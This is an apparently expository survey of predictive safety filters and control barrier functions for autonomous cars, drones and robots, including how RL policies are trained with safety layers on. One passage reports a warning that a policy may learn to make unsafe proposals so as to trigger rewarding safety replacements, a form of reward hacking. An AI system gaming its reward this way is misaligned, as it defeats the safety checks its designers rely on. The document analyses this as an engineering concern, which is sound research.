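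A learned filter then ran in a full-size drive-by-wire car while a human raced it around the oval. Before the bends, the filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians and cut the motor torque by more than 1,200 newton metres, slowing the car from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second. The car had to slow down early because taking the bend along the centre line at 13.5 metres per second would require a lateral acceleration of about 15 m/s², or 1.5 $g$, compared with 7.8 m/s² at the lower speed. A barrier function based only on the distance to the edge would not have reacted on the straight, where the car was still in the middle of the road. The car stayed within the road edges throughout, and each decision took about 3 milliseconds. In this design, the look-ahead happens during training, and the car evaluates only a one-step condition while driving.

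A network trained for one oval is of little use on other tracks. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained one that also takes the shape of the road ahead and the available grip as inputs. In simulation, it kept the car within bounds on 11 tracks it had not been trained on, and the car's speed was within 0.09 metres per second of that reached with networks trained for each track. On a full-size car, it was tested with a professional driver who tried to provoke it and with an automated racing controller. It kept the car within the lateral limits in every session, at accelerations of up to about 0.99 $g$. The limits apply to the car's centre of gravity and do not account for its width, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a violation.

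Sahin and colleagues call their learned set "uncertified" and report only what they observed. The term is accurate for both their set and the one in the earlier study, because nobody has proved that a controller can keep the car inside either. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that, in general, a filter's guarantee holds only to the extent that its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its safe set are valid.

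### Policies with several candidate actions

A filter can keep a car safe and still leave it stuck. Suppose a policy steers the car toward a parking space on the right, but a wall blocks the way. The filter selects the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, which may be to stop in front of the wall. At the next step, the policy proposes the same action again. Many learned policies also evaluate alternatives, such as parking on the left, but an ordinary filter receives only the action they rank first.

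Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, give the filter all the candidates at once. Each of $M$ candidates is a complete forecast trajectory with a weight $w_m$ for how much the policy favours it. A normal distribution $p_m$, centred on that trajectory, describes how far the car may stray from it. The filter chooses the permitted trajectory $X$ that is most probable under the mixture of all of them:

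$$\max_{X \text{ permitted}} \; \big[\, w_1\, p_1(X) + \dots + w_M\, p_M(X) \,\big] .$$

A trajectory scores well if it is close to any one candidate, so the filter can switch to the left-hand space when the car can't reach the right-hand one, without a separate rule for switching. Unlike a blend of two steering commands, the chosen trajectory still has to satisfy the collision constraints.

The experiment simulated a small car in a 30 by 20 metre parking area with four goals and fixed obstacles. Four policies, one for each goal, supplied the candidates. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the policy favoured at the start. The table gives the number of successes out of 50. A run counted as a success if the car came within 1.5 metres of any goal in 50 seconds without a collision.

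| Filter | Blocked, 1 s / 2 s horizon | Open, 1 s / 2 s horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Top candidate only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 50 |
| Each candidate filtered separately, best one chosen | 0 / 0 | 0 / 17 |
| All candidates in one problem | 48 / 50 | 50 / 49 |

No car collided under any filter, so every failure was a car that did not reach a goal in time. Solving the combined problem with the two-second horizon took about 80 milliseconds per step, within the 100 available. Filtering four candidates separately took 237 milliseconds in the blocked scenarios and 351 in the open ones.

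The filter has no terminal safe set, and Jun and Joa say that it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. In their simulation, though, once the filter has found one permitted plan, there is always another. This is because the obstacles never move and the vehicle model reaches any commanded speed, including zero, within one 0.1-second step. The car can therefore always stop at the next position of its old plan, which the filter has already checked. A real car needs more distance to stop than the model does. The extra distance is under a metre at parking speed, but at 20 metres per second the same filter with a two-second horizon could accept an action that leaves no room to stop. Jun and Joa plan to add a terminal set or a backup policy, and to extend the method to moving obstacles.

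The paper also derives an upper bound on how much reward the policy can lose because of the filter. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered and the original policy, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This divergence is infinite here, because the filter always picks a single action while the original policy is a continuous distribution over actions. The bound is therefore not useful, and the parking results are the only evidence of how much performance the filter preserves.

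## Allowing for errors in the model

The proof that a predictive safety filter keeps a car safe assumes that the car moves exactly as the model predicts. In the braking example, the model lets the car brake at up to 6 m/s². Suppose the road is wet and the tyres can manage only 4. The filter approves the first request to accelerate, as before, and half a second later the car is 39.75 metres from the obstacle at 21 metres per second. The filter now orders braking at 4.2 m/s², and the car brakes at 4. After another half second, the car has 29.75 metres left at 19 metres per second. By the filter's model it needs $19^2/12 \approx 30.1$ metres to stop, so the filter finds no plan. The car can still carry out the rest of its last plan, which is full braking, but it hits the obstacle at

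$$\sqrt{21^2 - 2\cdot 4\cdot 39.75} \approx 11 \text{ m/s},$$

or 40 km/h. No controller could have stopped the car from 39.75 metres. The mistake was to approve the first request.

A filter designed for 4 m/s² would have rejected the action. At 20 metres per second, it calculates a stopping distance of $20^2/8 = 50$ metres, exactly the distance available, so it brakes fully at once and the car stops in time. It brakes just as early on a dry road, where the car could have continued at 20 metres per second for another 16.7 metres. It overestimates the dry-road stopping distance by half at every speed, and a filter that also allowed for ice, at 2 m/s², would calculate three times the dry-road distance.

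Errors in modelled grip, actuator delay and imperfect tracking all make the car deviate from its forecast motion, and a filter has to allow for their combined effect.

### Tightening the constraints

Constraint tightening protects a plan against errors of limited size. The engineer sets an upper limit on the error in one step, works out how large the error can become by each later step of the forecast, and shrinks the permitted region by that amount. If the plan stays inside the smaller region, the car stays inside the original one.

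A model error that has little effect over one step can have a large effect over a full stop. If the model predicts braking at 6 m/s² and the car brakes at 4 m/s², then after half a second the car is 25 centimetres farther forward than predicted and moving 1 m/s faster. A stop from 21 m/s should take 3.5 seconds, and by then the car is more than 12 metres farther forward than predicted.

Errors grow much less if the car corrects them along the way. Suppose a car has 0.85 metres of room on each side of its lane, and each step of 0.1 seconds can push it up to 5 centimetres further from the plan. Without corrections, these errors can add up to 0.85 metres in 1.7 seconds. If steering corrections remove 20% of the existing error in every step, the largest possible error after $i$ steps, $e_i$, follows $e_{i+1} = 0.8\,e_i + 0.05$ and never exceeds 0.25 metres.

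| Forecast step | Largest error / room left, no corrections (m) | Largest error / room left, with corrections (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 / 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.25 / 0.60 | 0.17 / 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.22 / 0.63 |
| 20 | 1.00 / none | 0.25 / 0.60 |

Corrections use some of the available steering, so the filter also tightens the limits on the controls to keep some in reserve. The cautious braking filter, for example, plans with 4 m/s² of braking although 6 m/s² may be available. An emergency stop at full braking leaves no reserve for corrections, so the error grows unchecked.

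*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) considers a drone whose controller plans without feedback corrections. An existing error can grow by 5% per step, and by step 29 the possible error has a radius of about 9.41. Allowing for it cuts two of the drone's permitted ranges by 31% and 37%, which is why the paper stops at a 30-step horizon. With the same one-step error, the radius would be about 4.4 if old errors stayed constant and at most 1.5 if they shrank by 10% per step. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) considers a two-wheeled balancing robot with a feedback controller that reduces old errors to 81.5% of their size in each step, so the total never exceeds 5.4 times the one-step error.

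The size of the error can also depend on the plan. A car on a gentle path is easier to predict than one near the limit of its tyres' grip. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) therefore computes the margin during the optimisation, from the planned states and controls, so a gentler plan can have a smaller margin. In this design, which corrects errors as they arise, a longer horizon lets the controller find a plan from more states.

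### Why a plan still exists at the next step

With an exact model, the rest of the old plan is always available at the next step. With errors, the car is no longer on the old plan, so the proof has to show that a slightly different plan is still permitted. Wabersich and Zeilinger did this in their 2018 paper by choosing the margins in a particular way. Write each constraint as $g(x) \le 1$. At forecast step $i$ the plan has to satisfy $g(x_i) \le 1-\epsilon_i$, where

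$$\epsilon_0 = 0, \qquad \epsilon_{i+1} = \epsilon_i + \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the margin for the error of a single step. The number $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, and some controller could reduce the car's deviation from its plan to at most $\sqrt\rho$ times its previous size in every step.

If the car ends up slightly away from the state the old plan predicted, a new plan can reuse the old plan's remaining controls and add corrections that bring the car back towards the old plan. At step $i$ of the new plan, the remaining deviation uses up at most $\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}\epsilon$ of the margin. The old plan had a margin of $\epsilon_{i+1}$ at that point, and the new plan needs only $\epsilon_i$. The difference is $\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}\epsilon$, which covers the remaining deviation, so the new plan is permitted. The correcting controller only has to exist, not be built, because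 the filter's optimiser searches all plans, including the corrected one.

In their pendulum experiment, Wabersich and Zeilinger used $\rho = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a horizon of 20 steps. The margin grows to 38% by the end of the forecast, which shrinks the terminal safe set from 30 degrees on either side to about 18.6. With the same $\rho$ and $\epsilon$, a horizon of more than 57 steps would leave no permitted states.

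They prove that for every margin $\epsilon$ there is a model error small enough for the filter to tolerate, but they do not give its size. To find a value, they suggest simulating many randomly drawn models and starting states and lowering the tolerated error until every run stays within the tightened limits, so in practice the numbers in the filter come from a finite set of simulations.

### Every error within a bound, or a stated probability

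A *robust* guarantee holds for every sequence of errors within the bound, including the worst one. A *probabilistic* guarantee holds with a stated probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter has the second kind:

$$\Pr\big(x(k)\in\mathcal X \text{ and } u(k)\in\mathcal U \text{ for all } k\big) \ge p .$$

The words "for all $k$" make this a strong statement. If an error bound held with probability 99.99% at each step separately, it would fail about once every 17 minutes in a filter that makes ten decisions a second.

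The theorem can cover all steps at once because it treats the unknown part of the model as a fixed set of parameters. If there is a 95% probability that the true parameters lie within a certain range, there is also a 95% probability that the resulting error bound holds at every step, however long the car drives. In the other 5% of cases, the bound may fail repeatedly, for example in every fast bend. The theorem does not allow for parameters that change during the drive, as they do when a dry road becomes wet.

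Outside the bound, or in the remaining 5%, neither guarantee limits how severe a failure can be. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the filter designed for 4 m/s² would start braking 50 metres from the obstacle and still hit it at about 14 m/s. The filter designed for 6 m/s² would hit it at about 17 m/s. The extra caution reduces the damage in this example, but no theorem guarantees that it will in general.

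### Recovering after a violation

An ordinary filter has no solution once the car has left the set of states from which a permitted plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that a robust or probabilistic filter fails in the same way if a disturbance is larger than the filter was designed to handle.

A common remedy is to soften the constraints and solve two problems in turn. The first finds the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve, regardless of the policy's proposal. The second finds the action closest to that proposal among plans that violate the constraints no more than that minimum. On the wet road, with 29.75 metres left, the solution to the first problem is full braking, with a planned overshoot of about 33 centimetres. No other plan keeps the overshoot that small, so the second problem has the same solution and the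 car brakes fully.

This always produces an action, but it may never bring the system back within its constraints. At the next step, the rest of the old plan can contain just as much violation as before, so nothing forces the total to fall. The 2021 filter makes two changes. It tightens the softened constraints a little more at each forecast step, so a violation planned for step 5 becomes slightly smaller when it moves up to step 4. It also puts a control barrier function on the last forecast state, with a large weight $\alpha_f$, so that the plan has to approach the terminal safe set even if it cannot reach it within the horizon. The total violation becomes

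$$h(x) = \min \Big[ \alpha_f\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \|\xi_i\| \Big],$$

where $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the plan breaks the tightened constraints at step $i$, and $\xi_N$ the amount by which it misses the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for a large enough $\alpha_f$, $h$ is itself a control barrier function. It is zero where a plan without violations exists, and elsewhere it falls at every step.

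The system therefore returns towards the safe states from any start where $h$ is not too large. The proof requires an exact model and no further disturbances during the return. It does not limit how long the return takes, and the system may keep violating its constraints on the way. Such violations are acceptable for a following distance, or for a lane marking with a hard shoulder beyond it. If the constraint is an obstacle, violating it means a crash, and returning to the safe states afterwards does not undo that.

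The filter was tested in a simulation without other traffic, on a car travelling at around 5 metres per second that had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line. The forecast covered 2.5 seconds. The car started outside the limits, at the extreme points of the region covered by the proof, and every run shown converged to the safe set.

The method needs two optimisations per step, although the first can run while the policy is computing its action. The paper suggests training a neural network to approximate $h$, and *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) develops this idea. For linear systems with convex constraints, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) achieves recovery with one small quadratic program and also lets the engineer set how early the filter intervenes.

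### Five networks instead of one model

In the methods described so far, an engineer chooses the form of the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) instead uses five neural networks trained on recorded motion. Each network predicts the next state and estimates the random variation around it. Each also produces its own tube, a chain of ellipsoids meant to contain the system's future states. The filter accepts an action only if all five tubes stay within the constraints and end in the terminal set.

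Training starts with about 8,000 recorded steps from a safe but poorly performing controller, which is less than three minutes of operation at 50 steps a second. The terminal set grows as the filter finds more states from which a plan exists. Gronauer and colleagues estimate the set by drawing a convex outline around those states, but the outline may include unsafe states between them.

They simulated a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a two-jointed robot arm and a drone, and compared the filter with five other safe RL methods. Two of those also correct individual actions, using learned estimates of cost or risk. The paper plots the violations but doesn't give totals. The filter had clearly fewer violations than the other methods in most comparisons, though one of them did about as well on the drone. Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, cut the filter's violations by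 about a factor of ten. With that model, the pendulum had no violations and the drone had nearly none.

The safety argument assumes that the real system stays within the tubes or in the space between them. That space is safe only if the permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two permitted states never leaves it. The permitted region around a parked van is not convex. If one network forecasts that the car will pass on the left and another forecasts that it will pass on the right, both tubes avoid the van, but the space between them contains it.

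Adding networks makes the filter more conservative, but a single bad network can block every plan. In most cases, the filter failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but in the worst case on the robot arm it failed in about 39%.

### Keeping the plan where the networks agree

An optimiser tends to find plans that look safe only because the model is wrong there. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, added a constraint against this. Their filter, called UPSi, compares the random variation that the networks predict with the disagreement between them:

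$$\text{certainty} = \frac{\text{predicted variation}}{\text{predicted variation} + \text{disagreement}} .$$

Both quantities are variances, and the filter averages the ratio over all state variables. If the predicted variation is 1 and the disagreement is 0.1, the certainty is 0.91, which passes the threshold of 0.9 used for the pendulum and the drone. If the disagreement rises to 0.5 with the same predicted variation, the certainty falls to 0.67, below the threshold.

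Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that their tubes contain every state the system can reach. The proof assumes that, wherever certainty is high, the networks have negligible average error and do not underestimate the random variation. It also requires limits on how sharply the system's behaviour can change. In a cart-and-pole test where these limits were known, all 100,000 simulated runs stayed inside the tubes. They also prove that a permitted plan always exists, but only by assuming that each new tube fits inside the previous one, which is much of what they needed to prove.

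The filter they tested during RL leaves out much of this. It uses a simpler formula for the tubes, applies no feedback corrections, and checks certainty only along the centre of the plan. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees. They compared it with the 2024 ensemble filter in eight training runs per task. UPSi had fewer violations, most clearly for the cart and pole and the drone, but the paper again shows violations only in plots. It gives numbers for how often each filter found no plan.

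| UPSi / 2024 ensemble filter | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without a plan | 11 / 142 | 382 / 3,660 | 430 / 664 |
| As a share of all steps | 0.04% / 0.56% | 0.75% / 7.15% | 0.42% / 0.65% |
| Shortest average solving time in any run (s) | 0.04 / 0.25 | 0.27 / 0.41 | 10.0 / 4.7 |

A step where the filter finds no new plan is not a violation, because the filter can fall back on its previous plan. Still, the figures suggest that UPSi keeps the system in states from which it can find a way to safety. It also intervenes far more often. In evaluation, it changed between 81% and 100% of the drone policy's actions, although some changes may have been tiny. It takes ten seconds or more per decision, which is much too slow to fly a real drone.

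The size of the drone's tube shows how far the tested version is from a guarantee. Frauenknecht and colleagues chose the size by searching over parameter values, and the resulting tube corresponds to a probability of 40%. If the networks' estimates were accurate, the drone would be outside this tube more often than inside it. The tubes for the pendulum and for the cart and pole correspond to 70% and 95%. The only support for these settings is that they worked well in simulation.

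### Friction in the drifting study

The drifting car in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* depends heavily on grip, because its rear tyres are at their limit throughout. The policy outputs the curvature of the path to follow and a value for road friction. A controller uses both to calculate a steady drift that the car can hold. The filter checks only the curvature, so the friction value reaches the controller unchecked.

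The filter forecasts the car's motion over ten steps, during which the car must stay within 1.5 metres of its path. The forecast assumes constant speed, yaw rate and slip angle and leaves out friction, so it cannot predict whether the tyres will have too little grip for the planned drift. The filter has no margin for model error and no terminal safe set.

In an 18-second simulated drift, the filtered policy's average distance from the path was 26.0% smaller than the unfiltered policy's and 49.6% smaller than an MPC planner's. On three other tracks it also beat the MPC planner, with typical errors of 0.26 to 0.39 metres against 0.37 to 0.53. The study reports no counts of violations, but it says some early training episodes ended because the car strayed more than 5 metres from its path. Even with the filter on, the car went more than three times as far from the path in those episodes as the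 filter's constraint allows.

Learning the friction value made the drift more accurate, but the learned value may still be wrong. The reward depends on how closely the car follows its path, so a wrong friction value that cancels another error in the model earns the same reward as the true one.

### What justifies a bound learned from data

Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter derives its error bound from Bayesian statistics, starting with a range of plausible parameters and narrowing it as data arrive. The bound is valid only if the true system belongs to the family of models considered. Their pendulum model, for example, is a sum of first, third and fifth powers of the angle, speed and torque. For more flexible models, such as Gaussian processes, the theory requires the engineer to assume a limit on how irregular the true function can be.

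Disagreement between networks is weaker evidence. Suppose all five networks learned to forecast braking from recordings made on dry roads, and their inputs do not include the state of the road. On a wet road they will still agree on a deceleration of 6 m/s², and the forecast will be wrong despite the high certainty.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) bounds the errors of a learned model of the controlled system using conformal prediction, which does not rely on the networks' own estimates. One option is to calibrate each forecast step separately and add up the permitted failure rates. For a total failure rate of 5% over 20 steps, each step may fail in only 0.25% of cases, and calibration requires at least 399 recorded runs. Calibrating the largest error over the whole run requires at least 19 runs for the same total failure rate.

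As with forecasts of other drivers, the calibration may no longer hold once the filter changes how the system moves. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) therefore calibrates twice. The first calibration determines when a learned safe policy takes over from the ordinary controller. The second uses runs of the combined system to certify its safety for runs of that kind. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the point of takeover as the system runs, based on observed errors. Such a filter can respond to a wet road, but only after its forecasts have started to go wrong.

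In the braking example, that would be too late. While the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it moves the same way on a wet road as on a dry one. In the next half second, the filter commands braking at 4.2 m/s² and the car delivers 4 m/s², so its speed is only 0.1 m/s above the forecast. The first large error appears in the following half second, when the car should brake at 6 m/s² but does not. By then it is travelling at 17 m/s with 20.75 m left, and it needs about 36 m to stop on the wet road. Recordings of gentle driving, however long, have the same gap because they do not include the hard braking needed to show how hard the car can brake.

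## Training a policy with the safety layer switched on

Engineers can train a policy alone and add the safety layer afterwards, or keep the layer on throughout training. Adding it afterwards is simpler, and training runs faster because nothing has to check each action. But the policy then learns to drive a car that responds differently from the one it will control. It may learn to enter gaps in a way that the layer always blocks, and it gets no training in what to do after the layer blocks an action. This can cause chattering, in which the policy steers towards a limit, the layer stops it, and the policy steers towards the limit again at the next step.

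On a physical machine, keeping the safety layer on during training also prevents damage, since an untrained policy can take almost any action. Driving policies are trained mostly in simulators, where a crash does no damage, so for them the main benefit is practice driving with the layer on.

### What the learner records

A learning algorithm stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the layer changes an action, the algorithm can store the proposed action or the one the car carried out. Krasowski and colleagues compare four kinds of record in their benchmark:

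| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | What the executed action earned |
| Penalty | Proposed | The same, minus a penalty for the correction |
| Safe action | Executed | What the executed action earned |
| Both | One record of each | With the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

Suppose a car on a ramp is level with a lorry and has two actions, "merge" and "brake". Merging would hit the lorry and give a reward of −100. Braking loses a little time and gives a reward of −1. The safety layer always replaces "merge" with "brake", and the penalty for each correction is 2.

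| Training | Value learned for "merge" | Value learned for "brake" |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | −100 | −1 |
| Layer, naive record | −1 | −1 |
| Layer, penalty or both | −3 | −1 |
| Layer, safe action | No data | −1 |

The naive record credits the proposed action with the result of its replacement, so the policy never learns that merging here is bad. Proposing "merge" has the same value as proposing "brake" because the car brakes either way, and the policy may propose "merge" half the time or every time. In the merging system of Li and colleagues, the cost is also computed from the replacement, so a refused right turn looks no worse than idling. The reward that Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) use for their drifting car has no term for corrections either.

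If only the executed action is stored, the data never includes merging beside a lorry, so the network has to estimate the value of that action from similar situations. If merging into open gaps earned a reward of +10, the estimate may be high, and the policy will then keep proposing to merge beside the lorry.

The penalty fixes the ranking. It can be small because it applies to every refused proposal, whereas a crash penalty has to be enormous because crashes are rare. The penalty can still fail if the replacement is something the policy could not have chosen itself, such as a well-planned escape manoeuvre. The policy may then gain more reward from the replacement than it loses to the penalty, and so learn to make unsafe proposals that trigger it. Krasowski and colleagues warn of this kind of reward hacking.

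With continuous actions, the form of the penalty also matters. If projection reduces proposed accelerations of 3 and 4 m/s² to the permitted 2, both proposals lead to the same action, so the learner cannot tell which way to adjust (action aliasing). A fixed penalty does not fix this because it lowers both rewards equally. A penalty of $(a-2)^2$, where $a$ is the proposed acceleration, is 1 for the first proposal and 4 for the second, which steers the learner back towards the permitted range. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that without such a penalty, aliasing can stop learning altogether.

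Some methods treat the filter as part of the policy instead of the environment and pass gradients back through it, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* describes. Aliasing is then more harmful, because the executed action doesn't change when the proposal moves from 3 to 4. If the filter uses a learned model of the next state, errors in that model can also make its corrections point in inconsistent directions, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026).

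A learner that keeps adapting during operation also needs information about the safety layer's corrections. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026), a filter changed an aircraft's control commands, but the reference model used for adaptation did not include those changes. The learner treated the resulting difference as an error and pushed its parameters to their limits trying to correct it, which could make the aircraft less stable.

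### Which record works best

Krasowski and colleagues tested the records on a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs each. The penalty record, which used only a constant penalty, gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions, both when the layer replaced unsafe actions and when it projected them onto the nearest safe one. Its average reward was also higher than that of the policies trained without a layer.

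Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Projection changes an action only slightly, so the policy might have chosen the result itself, while a random replacement can be far from anything the policy would do. This mismatch matters most for algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy chose the actions they learn from. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from another controller's data, such as DDPG.

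### A drone trained with and without a filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a predictive safety filter while training a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, to fly a figure of eight. They made the permitted region 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would break the limits. To train with the filter, they corrected every action with it, subtracted $\alpha$ times the squared size of the correction from the reward, and started every episode from a state in which the filter could find a plan. The baselines trained without the filter, and some subtracted a penalty for each violation.

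The return in the table is a tracking score of at most 250, which does not count violations.

| | No layer, no penalty | No layer, violation penalty 0.1 | Layer, $\alpha = 1$ | Layer, $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Final return, filter on | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 | 210.7 |
| Final return, filter off | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 |
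| Computing time per training step (ms) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 11.6 | 13.5 |

The drop in training violations is large, but 0.22% is still one step in about 450, or one every nine seconds of flight. The remaining violations occurred because the group had softened the filter's constraints so that it always had a solution. There were no violations in the final evaluation with the filter on.

The evidence for better final performance is weaker. The best policy trained with the layer scored 214.1 and the best baseline 210.3, each with a standard deviation of about 14. The layer did make the flight smoother. The measure of how abruptly the controls changed fell from 16.4 with neither the layer nor a penalty to 7.5 at $\alpha = 1$ and 3.8 at $\alpha = 10$.

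Policies trained with the filter and safe starts reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so the total computing time roughly doubled. The trade is worthwhile on a real drone, where flight time is expensive, but not in a fast simulator.

The group also flew real drones using policies trained in a more detailed simulation with random variations. Over five flights each, the best policy trained with the layer scored 316.1, against 263.5 for the plain baseline and 311.7 for one with a violation penalty of 1, so an ordinary penalty achieved most of the improvement. During this training, violations occurred in 2.7% to 11.9% of steps even with the layer on, probably in part because the group set the filter's allowance for model error at 0.0515, although the largest error they measured was 0.1267.

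### Learning on a physical machine

Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, trained the policy directly on hardware, a laboratory rig with one degree of freedom. They used MPC in advance to find all combinations of state and control from which the rig can still satisfy its constraints. A filter then projects each proposed action onto this set, both during training and in later use. The set excludes states beyond what they call the "point of no return", where a violation is inevitable. In the braking example, the car passes that point if it accelerates a second time.

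The policy reportedly explored successfully and converged stably. Computing the safe set in advance avoids solving an optimisation problem at every step, but for a detailed car model the number of combinations becomes too large to compute, as it does in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The rig also has no other road users to predict, so the experiment supports learning with a hard safety filter but not using this approach in traffic.

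*Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber, 2026) used soft penalties instead, in a related simulation of a one-degree-of-freedom helicopter. The penalties substantially reduced violations, but on their own they do not block an unsafe action.

### Does the layer limit what the policy can achieve?

In the Munich lane-changing study, policies reached their goal less often with the layer on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter causes no such loss in the long run, because the best policy behind it performs exactly as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The policy can therefore still do anything a safe policy could do, and the filter replaces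 any other proposed action with a safe one.

The theorem assumes that training starts in safe states, that the environment's rules do not change, and that the learning algorithm would converge without the filter. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues found no violations during training, and final performance was at least as good as without the filter.

Safety layers for traffic are far from perfect in this sense. A layer designed for the worst-case behaviour of other drivers keeps the car out of many gaps that would have turned out harmless, and the policy cannot learn to use them however long it trains. The theorem also holds only if the same filter stays on after training. In the two-action example, a policy that always proposes merging into the lorry counts as optimal, because the filter always makes the car brake instead.

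### CBF-RL: filter in training, none in use

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, instead aim to train a policy that learns from the filter and then runs without it. Their filter applies a control barrier function $h$, such as the distance to an obstacle, to a simplified model in which the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity $v$. The safety condition is then $\nabla h^\top v \ge -\alpha h$. This is a single condition, linear in $v$, so a short formula gives the nearest permitted velocity and the filter needs no solver.

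The reward gains two terms:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\big(\nabla h^\top v + \alpha h,\; 0\big) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1 .$$

Suppose the robot is 1 metre from an obstacle, $\alpha$ is 1 per second and $\sigma$ is 0.5 metres per second. The robot may then approach at up to 1 metre per second, so if the policy asks for 2, the filter cuts the speed to 1. The first term of the safety reward is −1 and the second is $e^{-4} - 1 \approx -0.98$. In their navigation test, Yang and colleagues multiplied the sum of these two terms by 100, while progress towards the goal earned at most 20 per step.

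That test had a simulated point robot cross a field of obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

With the filter switched off, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. Adding the extra reward during training removed most of this dependence. Still with the filter off, training with both the filter and the reward beat training with the reward alone by only eight runs in 1,000, which could easily be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap widened, with 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the reward alone. The filter helped more clearly during training, where it prevented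 violations and sped up learning.

They then trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran it on the real robot without further training or a runtime filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when the velocity command would have taken it into them. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors without seeing them, relying on measurements of its own joints and motion. It climbed steps 30 centimetres high with this policy, but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without the filter and the extra reward.

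These demonstrations are impressive, but they don't guarantee that the robot will be safe on a new staircase. Nothing checks the network's output while the robot walks. The paper's theorem applies to a controller that satisfies the barrier condition at every step in the simplified model, and even then it allows a small violation that shrinks with the time step. The theorem doesn't show that the trained network satisfies the condition. The same method failed in 7.3% of runs in the navigation test with the filter off.

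In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) prove that, for linear systems, a suitable penalty makes the optimal policy safe even without the safety layer. Training produces only an approximation of that policy, which may still propose unsafe actions.

Yang and colleagues drop the filter because noisy estimates of the robot's state make it hard to use at runtime, though the policy is affected by the same noise. For a car, this kind of training is a good way to reduce how often the safety layer has to act, but it does not justify removing the layer.

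### When the layer is missing

A policy trained with a filter can depend on it heavily. The return of the drone trained at $\alpha = 1$ fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when the group switched off the filter. The Munich policies trained with a safety layer also crashed far more often without it than those trained without one. At $\alpha = 10$, the drone's average return was the same with and without the filter, but switching it off still made the results vary much more between runs. Without the filter, every policy in the study broke the limits.

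The safety layer can fail for a moment while the car is driving, for instance when the solver runs out of time. Suppose the layer changes 5% of proposals, the policy makes two decisions a second, and one check in 1,000 fails at random. If the car carries out the proposal whenever a check fails, an action that the layer would have changed gets through about every 2.8 hours. If the layer changed only 0.5% of proposals, this would happen about every 28 hours. Real failures are probably not random, since solvers tend to struggle in the same crowded situations where the policy makes its worst proposals. After a failed check, the car should therefore follow its stored backup plan instead of the policy.

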